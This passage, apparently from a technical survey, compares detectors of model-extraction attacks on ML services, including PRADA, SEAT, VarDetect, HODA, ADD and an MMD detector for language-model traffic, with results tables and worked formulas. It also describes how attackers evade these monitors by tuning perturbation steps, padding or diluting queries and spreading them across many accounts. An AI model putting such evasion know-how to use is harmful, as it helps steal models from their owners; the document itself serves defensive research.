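from the image it came from. With 784 pixels and a step of 0.1, that is 2.8 every time. The distances pile up at one value, with a scattering of larger ones left over from the real images that started the attack, and $W$ falls.

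### What PRADA caught

Juuti and colleagues tested PRADA on the handwritten digits of MNIST and the German traffic signs of GTSRB. They ran the attacks by Tramèr and Papernot and two of their own. T-RND moves each image toward a randomly chosen class, and COLOR shifts the color channels at random.

Juuti and colleagues simulated 30 benign clients with 6,000 queries each. Ten clients sent images from the same collections as the victims' training data. Another ten sent similar images from other sources, Belgian traffic signs and US Postal Service digits, and the last ten sent random pixels. They cut each client's queries into 120 blocks of 50 and counted a false positive for every block with at least one alarm.

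| Victim and $\delta$ | FPR | Tramèr: queries until alarm | Papernot | T-RND | COLOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 0.95 | 0% | 5,560 | 120 | 140 | not run |
| Digits, 0.96 | 0% | 5,560 | 120 | 130 | not run |
| Traffic signs, 0.87 | 0% | 5,020 | 430 | missed | 550 |
| Traffic signs, 0.90 | 0.6% | 5,020 | 430 | missed | 480 |
| Traffic signs, 0.94 | 0.1%, without road sequences | 5,020 | 430 | 440 | 440 |

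The results on the postal digits and Belgian signs are encouraging. Like the clinic's scans, these images come from a different source than the training data, and PRADA still produced no false alarms on them at the lower thresholds. But the FPR is a share of blocks, so a client who sends more queries can expect more false alarms. If the alarms at $\delta = 0.90$ were evenly distributed, a client with 6,000 queries would have about 0.7 of them, which is a lot if the owner closes an account at the first alarm.

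Most alarms came soon after the attacker began to send synthetic queries. The Papernot attack and T-RND start with 100 real digits or 430 real traffic signs, and whenever PRADA caught them, it did so within 40 queries of the switch to synthetic ones. Tramèr's attack starts with 5,000 random points, whose spacing PRADA treats as normal, so the alarm came only when the attack began searching for the decision boundary. Juuti and colleagues consider this delay harmless because the attack is slow to copy neural networks.

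An attacker stopped by an early alarm still keeps the surrogate trained so far. In the T-RND attack on digits, the surrogate scored 82.9% for agreement with the victim before any synthetic queries, using only real images. The full attack, with 102,400 queries, raised this to 97.9%. An early alarm protected much more on traffic signs, where the surrogate scored only 32.0% after 430 real images and 62.5% after the full COLOR attack.

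PRADA missed T-RND on traffic signs because of the size of the alterations. T-RND used a step of 64/255, compared with 25.5/255 in the original Papernot attack. A traffic-sign image has 3,072 color values, so the larger step can move a query 13.9 units instead of 5.5. The resulting distances happened to fit the distribution of distances between natural traffic signs.

An attacker can choose a step size that avoids detection, though it may produce a worse copy. Adding useless queries to restore the bell curve in the spacing also works in principle, but requires an estimated three to ten extra queries for each useful one.

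### Honest queries that are near-copies

Raising $\delta$ to 0.94 let PRADA detect T-RND after 440 queries, but it also made PRADA unsuitable for one of the most obvious uses of a traffic-sign classifier.

A car that approaches a sign photographs it repeatedly and may submit every frame. Juuti and colleagues simulated this with 207 sequences of 30 pictures, each sequence showing one sign as it gets closer. They kept the sequences intact, shuffled their order and sent all 6,210 pictures to the model, five times. Pictures of the same sign lie close together, while the first picture of a new sign may be far from everything before it. The distances between queries therefore include many small values and some much larger ones, as they do in an attack.

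These sequences caused many false alarms at a threshold of 0.94, so the 0.1% in the table excludes them. Avoiding all false alarms required a threshold of 0.87, at which PRADA doesn't detect T-RND. None of the three thresholds suits an owner who serves cars and also wants to detect T-RND, and Juuti and colleagues concede that PRADA perhaps can't be deployed reliably in every setting.

Similar trouble seems likely wherever honest users send related inputs, such as neighbouring slices of one medical scan or several attempts at the same blurred photograph. Juuti and colleagues recommend setting $\delta$ to the highest value that causes no false alarms during a trial period with only benign queries. The trial has to include such customers, or the threshold will be too high for them.

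### Counting similar pairs

PRADA tests the shape of the distribution, so unusual distances can be either short or long. A more direct approach is to look for queries that are suspiciously close to each other. Pixel distance is a poor measure of closeness because slightly rotating or shifting a picture can change many pixels while leaving the content the same.

Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, dealt with this problem in a detector for a related attack. Their attacker sends many slight variations of one picture to find a version that the model misclassifies. They trained a neural network, called a similarity encoder, to turn each image into a short list of numbers, such that similar-looking images get similar lists. The training minimises

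$$\lVert e_i - e_p \rVert_2^2 + \max\left(0,\; m^2 - \lVert e_j - e_n \rVert_2^2\right)$$

where $e_i$ and $e_p$ encode an image and an altered copy of it, and $e_j$ and $e_n$ encode two unrelated images. The first term pulls the copy toward the original. The second pushes the unrelated images apart until they are at least $m$ units from each other, after which it is zero. The short lists also take less space than the images, and the owner doesn't have to keep customers' pictures.

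Chen and colleagues flag a query when its average distance to the $k$ nearest earlier queries from the same account is too small. They set the threshold so that 0.1% of the training images would raise a flag if a client sent them in random order, and they cancel an account after a flag. At that rate, a customer who sent 1,000 varied pictures would have a 63% chance of raising at least one flag, if flags were independent. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a real service may need a lower rate.

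Zhang, Chen and Wagner (2021) applied a similarity encoder to model extraction in *SEAT*, short for "similarity encoder by adversarial training". At each step of adversarial training, the trainer looks for the small alteration that moves an image's encoding furthest from the original, rather than choosing one at random, and trains the encoder to withstand it. This suits the task because attacks like Papernot's alter images by a calculated step rather than by rotating them. SEAT flags an account when too many pairs of its queries have encodings closer together than a threshold.

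The number of similar pairs depends heavily on how many queries an account has sent, since 50 queries form 1,225 pairs and 500 form 124,750. Evidence against an attacker builds up quickly, but benign customers also accumulate similar pairs by chance. If one benign pair in 10,000 were similar, a customer would have about 12 similar pairs after 500 queries and about 1,250 after 5,000. An owner who uses a fixed limit therefore has to count pairs over a limited number of recent queries, or busy customers will eventually exceed it.

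An attacker can also reduce the number of pairs the detector compares by splitting queries across several accounts, because the detector never compares queries from different accounts. Ten accounts with 50 queries each contain only about a tenth as many pairs as one account with 500. Chen and colleagues measured their detector's success by the number of accounts an attacker would lose.

Losing accounts hinders an attacker if each replacement requires a new credit card and phone number, but it hinders an organised attacker only a little. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, cites a 2026 Anthropic report of distillation through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In Khilar's own tests on chat traffic, monitors that judged each account separately caught almost none of the campaigns that used 50 accounts.

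### PRADA and SEAT in a later test

Yao and colleagues compared PRADA and SEAT with their own detector, FDINet, on batches of 500 queries. They used the official version of PRADA and rebuilt SEAT, training the victim model for another 20 passes through the data and using it as the encoder. In the table, "altered copies" covers the Papernot attack and T-RND, and "public photographs" covers Knockoff Nets and a similar attack called ActiveThief. The generated images come from two attacks that need no real data.

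| Victim's task | Detector | Altered copies | Public photographs | Generated images | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | PRADA | 100% | 28–39% | 19–30% | 36% (0% in one test) |
| CIFAR10 | SEAT | 90–91% | 45–55% | 75–77% | 0% |
| Traffic signs | PRADA | 97% | 0–1% | 1–16% | 9% |
| Traffic signs | SEAT | 74–77% | 55–65% | 85–89% | 4% |
| Faces | PRADA | 100% | 1–3% | 5–9% | 6% |
| Faces | SEAT | 79–89% | 0% | 79–90% | 0% |
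| Skin cancer | PRADA | 98% | 26–28% | 23–34% | 1% |
| Skin cancer | SEAT | 69–73% | 62–63% | 81–87% | 2% |

PRADA caught nearly every batch of altered copies, the kind of query Juuti and colleagues designed it to detect, but few batches of other kinds. On CIFAR10, it flagged benign batches more often than batches from Knockoff Nets, even though Yao and colleagues had used separate validation data to set its threshold for a low false positive rate. Results on generated images vary between tests. Schwarzer and colleagues used other generators and found that PRADA caught more than 80% of such queries when they came from one account.

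SEAT was somewhat worse than PRADA at detecting altered copies but far better at detecting generated images, and it raised fewer false alarms on three of the four tasks. It probably did better on generated images because images from one generator resemble each other, no matter how far apart their pixel values are. SEAT also caught over half of the public-photograph batches on traffic signs and skin cancer. This may be partly because its encoder started as a classifier, and such networks tend to place images of the same class close together, even when neither is a copy of the other. SEAT caught none of the public-photograph batches on faces, where the attacker's photographs came from a large public collection of portraits.

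Yao and colleagues benefit if rival detectors do poorly, and one of their comparisons is unfair. PRADA could not detect anything in batches of 50 queries, because it doesn't test a client until it has more than 100 distances. SEAT has no such minimum, but batches that small gave it few pairs to count. It caught 4–11% of the altered-copy batches at 50 queries and 69–91% at 500.

### What the spacing can't reveal

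Both detectors need a distance measure that reflects what matters about an input. Juuti and colleagues regard this measure as the only part of PRADA that depends on the type of data, and suggest decibels for sound and the sum of absolute differences for malware. For text, *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) and *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026) apply both detectors to sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a sentence's meaning. The choice of distance is less obvious for graphs, because they can differ in their nodes, features and edges.

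A good distance measure helps only if the attack leaves a detectable pattern in the distances between its queries, and that pattern is clearest when the attack builds new queries from earlier ones. Random queries are enough to copy a logistic regression exactly, yet their spacing is almost ideal by PRADA's standard, as the ten clients who sent random pixels showed.

Queries that use real images are also hard to detect by their spacing. In a separate experiment, Juuti and colleagues trained a surrogate on the victim's answers to 50 real digits per class, with no synthetic queries. With those 500 queries, the surrogate scored 93% for agreement with the victim on test digits. Benign clients in the PRADA test had sent the same kind of digits, up to 6,000 each, without triggering an alarm at either digit threshold.

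## Comparing a batch of queries with benign data

PRADA and SEAT use only the distances between one client's queries, so a hundred well-spaced photographs unrelated to the model's task can pass. Another kind of detector treats a client's recent queries as a sample and tests whether they could have come from the same distribution as benign queries, which statisticians call the two-sample problem. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, note that with only one query this problem reduces to anomaly detection, which is what a per-query score does.

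### Why a batch reveals more than a query

Suppose a score averages 0 on benign queries and 0.3 on an attacker's, with a standard deviation of 1 for both. An owner who accepts an FPR of 5% will catch only about 9% of the attacker's queries. But the average of 100 independent scores has a standard deviation of 0.1, so the difference of 0.3 is then three standard deviations. If the owner judges batches of 100 queries, still at an FPR of 5%, the TPR rises to about 91%.

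A batch also has properties that a single query lacks, such as variety. An attacker who sends one ordinary picture 100 times passes any test of individual queries, but no customer's traffic has so little variety.

Queries can even be too ordinary. In 3,072 dimensions, the number of color values in a CIFAR10 image, nearly every point drawn from a standard normal distribution lies about 55 units from the center. The density is highest at the center itself, yet points there almost never occur. A detector that blocks only low-density queries, as FlowGuard does, would let them through. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, suspect that this is why density models can rate house numbers above their own training images. They propose to flag a batch of $M$ queries if

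$$\left| \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} -\log p(x_m) - H \right| > \epsilon$$

where $H$ is the average of $-\log p$ over the training data. A batch can therefore fail by being too probable as well as too improbable. The test worked in several cases where a plain density threshold had failed, but results for the same pair of image collections varied drastically between density models.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

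Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares two samples directly, without a density model. It needs a kernel, a function $k$ that measures how similar two inputs are. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel, which is 1 for identical inputs and falls toward 0 as they move apart:

$$k(x, y) = e^{-\lVert x - y \rVert^2 / 2\sigma^2}$$

The width $\sigma$ sets how quickly it falls. For benign queries $x_1, \dots, x_m$ and a client's queries $y_1, \dots, y_n$, Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, give this unbiased estimate of the squared MMD:

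$$\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}}^2 = \frac{1}{m(m-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} k(x_i, x_j) + \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} k(y_i, y_j) - \frac{2}{mn} \sum_{i,j} k(x_i, y_j)$$

The first two terms are the average similarity within each sample, and the last is twice the average similarity between them.

Take the benign points 0 and 1, the client's points 3 and 4, and a width of 1. Each sample has one pair of points, 1 unit apart, with a similarity of $e^{-1/2} = 0.6065$. The four pairs that cross between the samples are 3, 4, 2 and 3 units apart, and their similarities average 0.0395. The estimate is

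$$0.6065 + 0.6065 - 2 \times 0.0395 \approx 1.13$$

If the client's points are 0.5 and 1.5 instead, the similarity within each sample is unchanged, but the average between samples rises to 0.7430. The estimate becomes

$$0.6065 + 0.6065 - 2 \times 0.7430 \approx -0.27$$

The estimate can be negative even though the true squared MMD, being a squared distance, can't be. It is negative here because three of the four cross pairs are only 0.5 apart, closer than the points within either sample. An unbiased estimate must average zero when the two distributions are the same, so it must sometimes fall below zero. The owner can read a negative value as no evidence of a difference.

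A biased version counts each point's similarity to itself and divides by $m^2$ and $n^2$. It gives 1.53 and 0.12 in the two examples. It is never negative, but it tends to be positive even when both samples come from the same distribution.

With a Gaussian kernel, the true MMD is zero only if the distributions are identical, but Gretton and colleagues mention a polynomial kernel that can't distinguish distributions with the same mean and variance. The estimate also depends on the Gaussian kernel's width. For the first example, it is almost zero at a width of 0.1, where the kernel treats all the points as unrelated, and at 100, where it treats them as nearly the same. Rabanser and colleagues use the median distance between points in the combined sample to set the width.

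*On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* (2014) describes how kernel tests also become less likely to detect a real difference as the number of dimensions grows. Detectors therefore usually reduce each query to a short list of numbers before comparing samples. Many different inputs can produce the same list, so this step can hide a shift. Rabanser and colleagues consider this unlikely when nobody is trying to cause it, but they don't offer their method as a defence against attackers.

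MMD needs only a measure of similarity, so it also works on inputs other than images. Gretton and colleagues applied it to graphs, and Liu and colleagues apply it to sentence embeddings in their 2026 detector for language-model traffic.

### VarDetect and the last 100 queries

*Stateful Detection of Model Extraction Attacks* (Pal, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) presents VarDetect, which applies MMD to each client's last 100 queries. VarDetect first reduces every image to 32 numbers with a variational autoencoder. This network learns to compress images into short codes and restore them, while keeping the codes close to a chosen normal distribution.

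Pal and colleagues train the autoencoder on the victim's training images and on the same images mixed with random noise. Training pulls the codes of the original images toward 0 in every dimension and the codes of the noisy images toward 5. The owner therefore needs the training data and the autoencoder, but no examples of attacks.

Once a client's queue is full, VarDetect compares the codes in the queue with those of the training images after every new query. To save time, it draws 20 codes from each set, computes the biased form of MMD, and averages the results of 100 such draws. The score combines five kernel widths and isn't squared, so its thresholds don't apply to the unbiased formula.

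Pal and colleagues tested 12 attacks, grouped by whether they sent random points, altered copies of real images, or public photographs. Some of their benign clients sent images from the victim's own test set. Others sent related images from classes the victim was not trained on, such as other kinds of traffic signs. The table shows which clients set off an alarm, with one attack representing each group.

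| Threshold | Clothing model | Traffic-sign model | House-number model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | all attacks, benign clients with new classes | all attacks, benign clients with new classes | all attacks |
| 0.5 | all attacks | all attacks | all attacks |
| 1.0 | all attacks | random points, altered copies | random points, altered copies |
| 1.5 | all attacks | random points | random points |

A threshold of 0.5 gives a perfect result, but Pal and colleagues could see that only because they had the attacks to compare. The table also has only one outcome per type of client, so it doesn't give true or false positive rates over many clients.

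In another experiment, attackers with a budget of 100,000 queries were blocked at the first alarm. On traffic signs, blocking reduced the surrogate's accuracy from 94.0% to 6.7% when the attacker used public photographs, but only from 90.4% to 54.1% when the attacker used altered copies of real traffic signs. The second surrogate probably kept more of its accuracy because that attack starts from real signs.

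An attacker can dilute the queue with benign images. At a threshold of 0.25, VarDetect caught every tested attack on the three models when attack queries made up 15% of the queue, except the attack using public photographs on the traffic-sign model, which it caught at 25%. On the clothing model, it missed all three representative attacks at 5%, though at that level only one in 20 of the attacker's queries is useful. Pal and colleagues also tested an attacker who altered images with full knowledge of the autoencoder. No attempt succeeded, but they tried only one method of altering the images.

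### HODA and the difficulty of queries

*HODA* (Sadeghzadeh, Sobhanian and colleagues, 2021) reduces each query to a single number, its hardness. As a network trains, its prediction for a clear picture of a dog settles early, while its prediction for a confusing picture may keep changing until the end. The owner saves snapshots of the victim during training and runs each query through all of them. The hardness is the position, counted from 0, of the first snapshot from which the predicted class stays the same. If five snapshots predict cat, dog, dog, dog, dog, the hardness is 1. If they predict cat, dog, cat, dog, dog, it is 3. The owner doesn't need to know the correct class to calculate this.

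Benign queries include many easy images. Attack queries include few, whether they are altered copies or public photographs, because they lie outside the regions that the training data covers well. HODA counts how many of a client's queries have each hardness and compares the resulting histogram $H_u$ with a benign one, $H_n$, by the Pearson distance:

$$PD(H_n, H_u) = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(H_n, H_u)}{\sigma_{H_n} \sigma_{H_u}}$$

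This distance is 0 when the two histograms rise and fall together and 2 when they are exact opposites. Suppose 100 benign queries typically split into 70, 12, 8, 5 and 5, from easiest to hardest. A client with 64, 14, 10, 6 and 6 has a distance of 0.0005, while one with 15, 20, 20, 20 and 25 has a distance of 1.82. The threshold for 100 queries to the CIFAR10 model was 0.044 with five snapshots.

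The Pearson distance can miss an unusual client because it depends on the pattern of the bars but not on how pronounced the pattern is. A client with bars of 32, 17, 17, 17 and 17 has fewer than half the usual number of easy queries, yet its distance is only 0.005, well under the threshold.

HODA sets its threshold to the largest distance among 40,000 random sequences of benign images, so it needs no attack data. Sadeghzadeh and colleagues simulated 10,000 benign clients and 10,000 attackers for each attack, and tested PRADA and VarDetect on the same traffic. VarDetect has no threshold of its own, so they set one by HODA's rule. In the table, "altered copies" covers the Papernot attack and a version of T-RND, and "public photographs" covers Knockoff Nets with two image collections.

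| Victim | Detector | Queries | FPR | Altered copies | Public photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | PRADA | 500 | 0.05% | 94–97% | 2–4% |
| CIFAR10 | VarDetect | 100 | 0.15% | 100% | 1–17% |
| CIFAR10 | VarDetect | 500 | 0.13% | 100% | 74–100% |
| CIFAR10 | HODA, 5 snapshots | 100 | 0.01% | 100% | 94% |
| CIFAR10 | HODA, 11 snapshots | 100 | 0.02% | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 | VarDetect | 100 | 0.09% | 100% | 2–7% |
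| CIFAR-100 | VarDetect | 500 | 0.13% | 100% | 93–100% |
| CIFAR-100 | HODA, 5 snapshots | 100 | 0.02% | 100% | 97–98% |
| CIFAR-100 | HODA, 11 snapshots | 100 | 0.02% | 100% | 100% |

VarDetect did far worse on public photographs here than in its original test, at least with 100 queries. The strict threshold explains part of this. For one of the two photograph collections on CIFAR10, VarDetect caught 17% of attackers but had an AUROC of 94%, so a looser threshold would have caught many more attackers, with more false alarms.

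HODA also did well on the task where the per-query scores failed, in which the attacker sends ImageNet photographs to a model that classifies 256 kinds of everyday objects. It caught at least 97% of these attackers after 50 queries and 99.9% after 100, with an FPR of at most 0.02%.

The false alarm rates are less impressive than they look because all 10,000 benign clients drew their queries at random from the same 6,000 test images, so they differed only by chance. When Sadeghzadeh and colleagues simulated clients who sent the CIFAR10 model similar images from another collection, STL10, the false alarm rate rose from 0.02% to 5.27%. They report that a threshold of 0.25 would reduce it to almost zero with little loss of detection, but a model's owner would need a sample of such clients' queries to know that.

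In the HODA experiments, the attacker also had 1,000 benign images to mix in. Longer windows restored detection in every case except Knockoff Nets on CIFAR10 with 90% benign queries, which HODA didn't catch reliably even with 4,000 queries. An attacker using that mixture has to send ten times as many queries.

### Comparing features class by class

The detector by Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Defense Against Model Stealing Based on Account-Aware Distribution Discrepancy*, compares a client's queries with the training data separately for each class. The owner stores the mean $\mu_c$ and covariance $\Sigma_c$ of the victim's internal features for each class $c$ in the training data. For each account, the server keeps the features of the last $N$ queries and groups them by predicted class. Account-aware Distribution Discrepancy (ADD) then measures the squared Fréchet distance between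 the two sets of statistics:

$$d_c = \lVert \mu_c - \mu_c^a \rVert^2 + \mathrm{tr}\left[ \Sigma_c + \Sigma_c^a - 2(\Sigma_c \Sigma_c^a)^{1/2} \right]$$

The superscript $a$ marks the account's statistics. With a single feature, the distance is the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. If the training data has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the account has mean 1 and standard deviation 2, the distance is 1 + 1 = 2. The account's score is the average distance across classes, weighted by the share of its queries in each class.

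A customer who asks about only three of the ten digits therefore gets a low score as long as those digits look normal. A simpler version that ignored classes did badly with such customers. ADD's approach also means it can't detect an unusual mix of classes. An attacker who sends good photographs of all 200 bird species would get a low score, even if real customers mostly send photographs of robins.

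Mei and colleagues count benign accounts as positives, the reverse of the usual convention in attack detection. The table shows their results converted to the TPR at an FPR of 5%.

| Victim's task | Benign queries | Attack queries | Window | ADD | Highest probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | test set | clothing | 8 | 100% | 94.7% |
| CIFAR10 | test set | CIFAR-100 | 8 | 100% | 65.5% |
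| CIFAR-100 | test set | CIFAR10 | 256 | 88.9% | 39.9% |
| 17 flowers | test set | indoor scenes | 32 | 100% | 48.8% |
| Digits | postal digits | clothing | 16 | 92.0% | 43.2% |
| Digits | three of the postal digits | clothing | 16 | 85.5% | 42.4% |
| CIFAR10 | STL10, nine classes | CIFAR-100 | 16 | 98.9% | 42.2% |
| CIFAR10 | STL10, three classes | CIFAR-100 | 16 | 98.2% | 42.3% |

The comparison gives ADD an advantage because ADD pools 8 to 256 queries, while the other score uses only one. Still, perfect detection from eight queries is remarkable. ADD needs a longer window on CIFAR-100, probably because 256 queries spread over 100 classes average fewer than three per class, too few to estimate a covariance well.

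In the last four rows, the customers' images differ from the training data, and ADD still does well. But the 5% in those rows is 5% of those customers, so the figures assume that the owner set the threshold using their traffic. An owner who set it using the victim's test images might flag more of these customers.

In the full defence, D-ADD, the server returns a random class when the score exceeds the threshold. Mei and colleagues set the threshold to keep the victim's accuracy on test images nearly unchanged, and the largest loss was 0.09 percentage points. On CIFAR10, the accuracy of surrogates from Knockoff Nets and two attacks that generate their own images fell from 87–91% to 10–11%, about the same as random guessing.

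Mei and colleagues also tested an attacker who mixed 5,000 images from the victim's own distribution with ten times as many others. The CIFAR10 surrogate scored 89.3% without the defence and 25.9% with it. They count this as a success because a surrogate trained on the 5,000 images alone scored 70.8%, so the extra queries made the surrogate worse. However, an attacker could send only those 5,000 images, which ADD would be unlikely to flag.

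### What pooling costs

All three detectors let some queries through before they can classify an account. This matters little if the attack needs many queries. For example, surrogates that Sadeghzadeh and colleagues trained on 100 answers from the CIFAR10 model reached only 17–18% accuracy. But the semi-supervised attack by Jagielski and colleagues needs only 250 queries, so it would finish before a detector with a window of 500 queries produced its first result. ADD starts sooner because it fills each new account's window with training images, but those images also make an attacker's first queries look more benign.

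These methods need little storage per account. VarDetect stores 100 codes of 32 numbers, and HODA stores only 5 or 11 counts. ADD stores 64 KB for a window of 64 queries with 256 features each, so one gigabyte is enough for 16,384 accounts. HODA's main burden is computation, since every query has to pass through 5 or 11 networks instead of one. The networks can run in parallel if the owner has enough processors.

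Pooling queries also makes an alarm harder to interpret. Rabanser and colleagues explain that a test on whole samples can't determine which query is out of place, and when they tried to find the responsible queries by removing some, the results were unremarkable. If several people share an account, one attacker can therefore affect everyone's answers, or go unnoticed among the benign queries.

Longer windows also make honest customers' queries easier to distinguish from the benign data. Suppose an honest customer's queries differ from the benign average by 0.1 standard deviations, perhaps because of an unusual camera. Over 100 independent queries, this difference is one standard error of the mean, which is unremarkable, but over 2,500 it is five. With enough queries, nearly every customer will differ measurably from the training set.

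Finally, the owner has to know which queries come from the same attacker. Sadeghzadeh and colleagues estimate that an attacker could avoid HODA by splitting 50,000 queries among 500 accounts, which they think would greatly raise the cost of the attack. But the three distillation campaigns that Anthropic reported in 2026 used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts in total.

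## Setting the window, the threshold and the benign reference

The owner of a batch detector must choose how many queries to put in a window, what score raises an alarm, and which past traffic to treat as benign. Liu and colleagues varied all three in their 2026 detector for language-model services, which applies MMD to sentence embeddings and sets its alarm threshold without examples of attacks.

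### From past queries to an alarm

The owner prepares the detector in advance:

1. Collect past queries from honest users and turn each one into an embedding with a fixed sentence encoder.
2. Put 80% of the queries in a reference pool and set aside the other 20% to measure false alarms.
3. Take the median distance between benign embeddings as the basic kernel width, and average four Gaussian kernels with widths of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 times that distance.
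4. Draw two batches of 1,500 queries from the reference pool and compute the unbiased squared MMD between them. Do this 1,000 times. The results form the null distribution, which is the range of scores that chance produces when both batches are benign.
5. Set the threshold at the 95th percentile of these scores.

Once 1,500 new queries have arrived, the detector draws 20 batches of 1,500 queries from the reference pool. It computes the squared MMD between the new queries and each batch, averages the 20 results, and raises an alarm if the average exceeds the threshold.

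Liu and colleagues measured an FPR of 0.3%, although 5% of the null scores lie above the threshold. The FPR is lower because a new window's score is the average of 20 comparisons, which varies less than the single comparison behind each null score.

We can work out how much less. When both batches are benign and equally large, the random error in the squared MMD has three uncorrelated parts. One comes from the new window, one from the reference batch and one from the comparison between them, and their variances are in the ratio 1:1:2. Averaging over $L$ independent reference batches leaves the first part unchanged and divides the other two by $L$, so

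$$\frac{\text{variance of the averaged score}}{\text{variance of a null score}} = \frac{1 + 3/L}{4}$$

For $L = 20$ this is 0.29, so the standard deviation of the averaged score is 54% of a null score's. If the scores followed a normal distribution, the threshold would be 1.64 standard deviations above the mean for null scores but 3.07 for averaged ones, which gives an FPR of about 0.1%. The real distribution has a longer upper tail, so we would expect a slightly higher rate. Liu and colleagues also tried three other settings, and the formula fits two of them. The FPR was 5.3% with one reference batch (predicted 5%) and 0.3% with five (predicted 0.5%). With ten it was 1.1%, well above the predicted 0.2%, perhaps because a few extra false alarms can change such a low rate.

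The percentile is therefore a poor guide to the FPR, and the owner has to measure the FPR on queries held out from calibration. Using one reference batch instead of 20 would produce about 18 times as many false alarms at the same 95th percentile. Averaging the null scores in the same way as the new ones would roughly halve the threshold and bring the FPR close to 5%.

### Fourteen attacks compared

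Liu and colleagues tested the detector on 14 pairs of attack and benign traffic. The attackers sent generated medical questions, reading-comprehension questions inside a template, or text derived from Wikipedia. The benign queries usually came from the victim's own task, such as film reviews for a model that judges whether a review is positive. For each pair, they split the benign data at random three times. Each time, they scored 50 benign windows, 50 windows of only attack queries, and 50 windows at each of four lower attacker fractions.

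They also adapted six other detectors to the same embeddings and windows. Their Mahalanobis score is the average distance of the queries from the center of the benign embeddings. Pseudo-energy clusters the benign embeddings and computes an energy score using the clusters as classes. DATE uses a network trained on benign text to detect substituted words, and CAP measures how much of the embedding space the queries cover.

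| Detector | FPR | TPR at 5% attacker fraction | 10% | 25% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.3% | 59.0% | 93.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Mahalanobis | 14.2% | 70.5% | 83.2% | 91.9% | 99.0% | 100% |
| SEAT | 13.6% | 31.7% | 64.5% | 93.2% | 97.9% | 100% |
| DATE | 12.5% | 39.7% | 56.7% | 86.1% | 95.0% | 99.3% |
| Pseudo-energy | 14.3% | 54.0% | 66.7% | 74.5% | 78.8% | 78.6% |
| CAP | 16.8% | 26.4% | 34.8% | 61.9% | 86.0% | 95.4% |
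| PRADA | 7.3% | 18.9% | 25.4% | 58.2% | 66.3% | 77.8% |

The detectors' false positive rates (FPRs) differ so much that their true positive rates (TPRs) are hard to compare. Mahalanobis caught more of the most diluted attacks than MMD did, but it raised 47 times as many false alarms. Averaging over 20 reference batches accounts for much of MMD's low FPR, but not for its lead over PRADA. With a single reference batch, MMD still caught 56.4% of windows at the 5% attacker fraction with an FPR of 5.3%, while PRADA caught 18.9% with an FPR of 7.3%.

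MMD's averages also hide large differences between attacks. At the 5% fraction, it caught every window of template questions but only 4% of windows in which the attacker sent Wikipedia sentences to models for SQuAD and BoolQ, two sets of questions based on Wikipedia articles. At the 10% fraction, the 93.7% in the table is an average of 61% and 51% in those two cases and at least 99% in each of the other 12. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, an October 2026 benchmark that shares two authors with the MMD study, similarly found that MMD recognized queries that an attacker had generated from templates and follow-up questions. It could hardly distinguish natural queries from benign traffic.

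A higher attacker fraction doesn't always make detection easier. In one test, the attacker sent Wikipedia sentences to a model that rates film reviews. The adapted PRADA flagged 69% of windows at an attacker fraction of 25%, none at 50% and all at 100%. This is probably because mixing two kinds of text first pushes PRADA's statistic out of the benign range on one side, but as the attacker fraction rises further, the statistic moves back through the range and out the other side. MMD measures the size of a difference in any direction, so it doesn't have this problem.

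### Older detectors on text

PRADA and SEAT originally used one-sided rules. PRADA raised an alarm only when the distances between queries looked less normal than usual, and SEAT only when too many queries were alike. In text, an attack can also produce the opposite deviation. For example, film reviews resemble each other, while Wikipedia sentences cover many subjects, so an attacker who sends Wikipedia sentences may have fewer similar pairs than an honest customer who sends reviews.

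Liu and colleagues therefore gave four of the adapted detectors two-sided rules, which raise an alarm when the score is unusually high or low. The table compares the two kinds of rule, with TPRs averaged over the five attacker fractions.

| Detector | FPR, one-sided | TPR, one-sided | FPR, two-sided | TPR, two-sided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEAT | 7.0% | 33.9% | 13.0% | 78.2% |
| CAP | 6.6% | 25.3% | 12.6% | 64.7% |
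| DATE | 4.0% | 53.7% | 4.0% | 76.5% |

PRADA's average TPR rose by 30.4 percentage points. For SEAT and CAP, adding the second side nearly doubled the false alarms, as we would expect from a rule that also flags a second tail of the benign distribution. But the gain in detection was much larger than the increase in false alarms.

Without these adaptations, the older methods performed poorly on text. PRADA raised alarms on 51.6% of benign streams and 49.0% of attack streams. SEAT flagged 14.3% of benign accounts and 15.0% of attackers. DATE had an AUROC of 49.5% when it scored queries one at a time, about the same as guessing. The Mahalanobis method reached 70.1%, compared with at least 97.6% on the tasks in its original evaluation.

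These tests may be somewhat unfair to the older detectors, because an owner using PRADA on text would presumably tune it first. But they show that an owner can't carry over a threshold, or even the direction of an alarm, from images to text.

### How long a window has to be

In a mixed window, an attacker fraction of $\rho$ moves the distribution of queries only part of the way from the benign distribution $P_b$ to the attacker's distribution $P_a$. The squared MMD shrinks with the square of that fraction:

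$$\mathrm{MMD}^2\big((1-\rho)P_b + \rho P_a,\; P_b\big) = \rho^2\, \mathrm{MMD}^2(P_a, P_b)$$

At an attacker fraction of 5%, the signal is 1/400 of its size in a pure attack. The random error in the estimate is proportional to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of queries in the window. The ratio of signal to error therefore grows with $\rho^2 n$. Liu and colleagues measured the effect on five of the 14 pairs, and the TPR rises with this quantity:

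| Window | Attacker fraction | $\rho^2 n$ | TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 queries | 5% | 0.25 | 1.2% |
| 100 queries | 10% | 1 | 4.8% |
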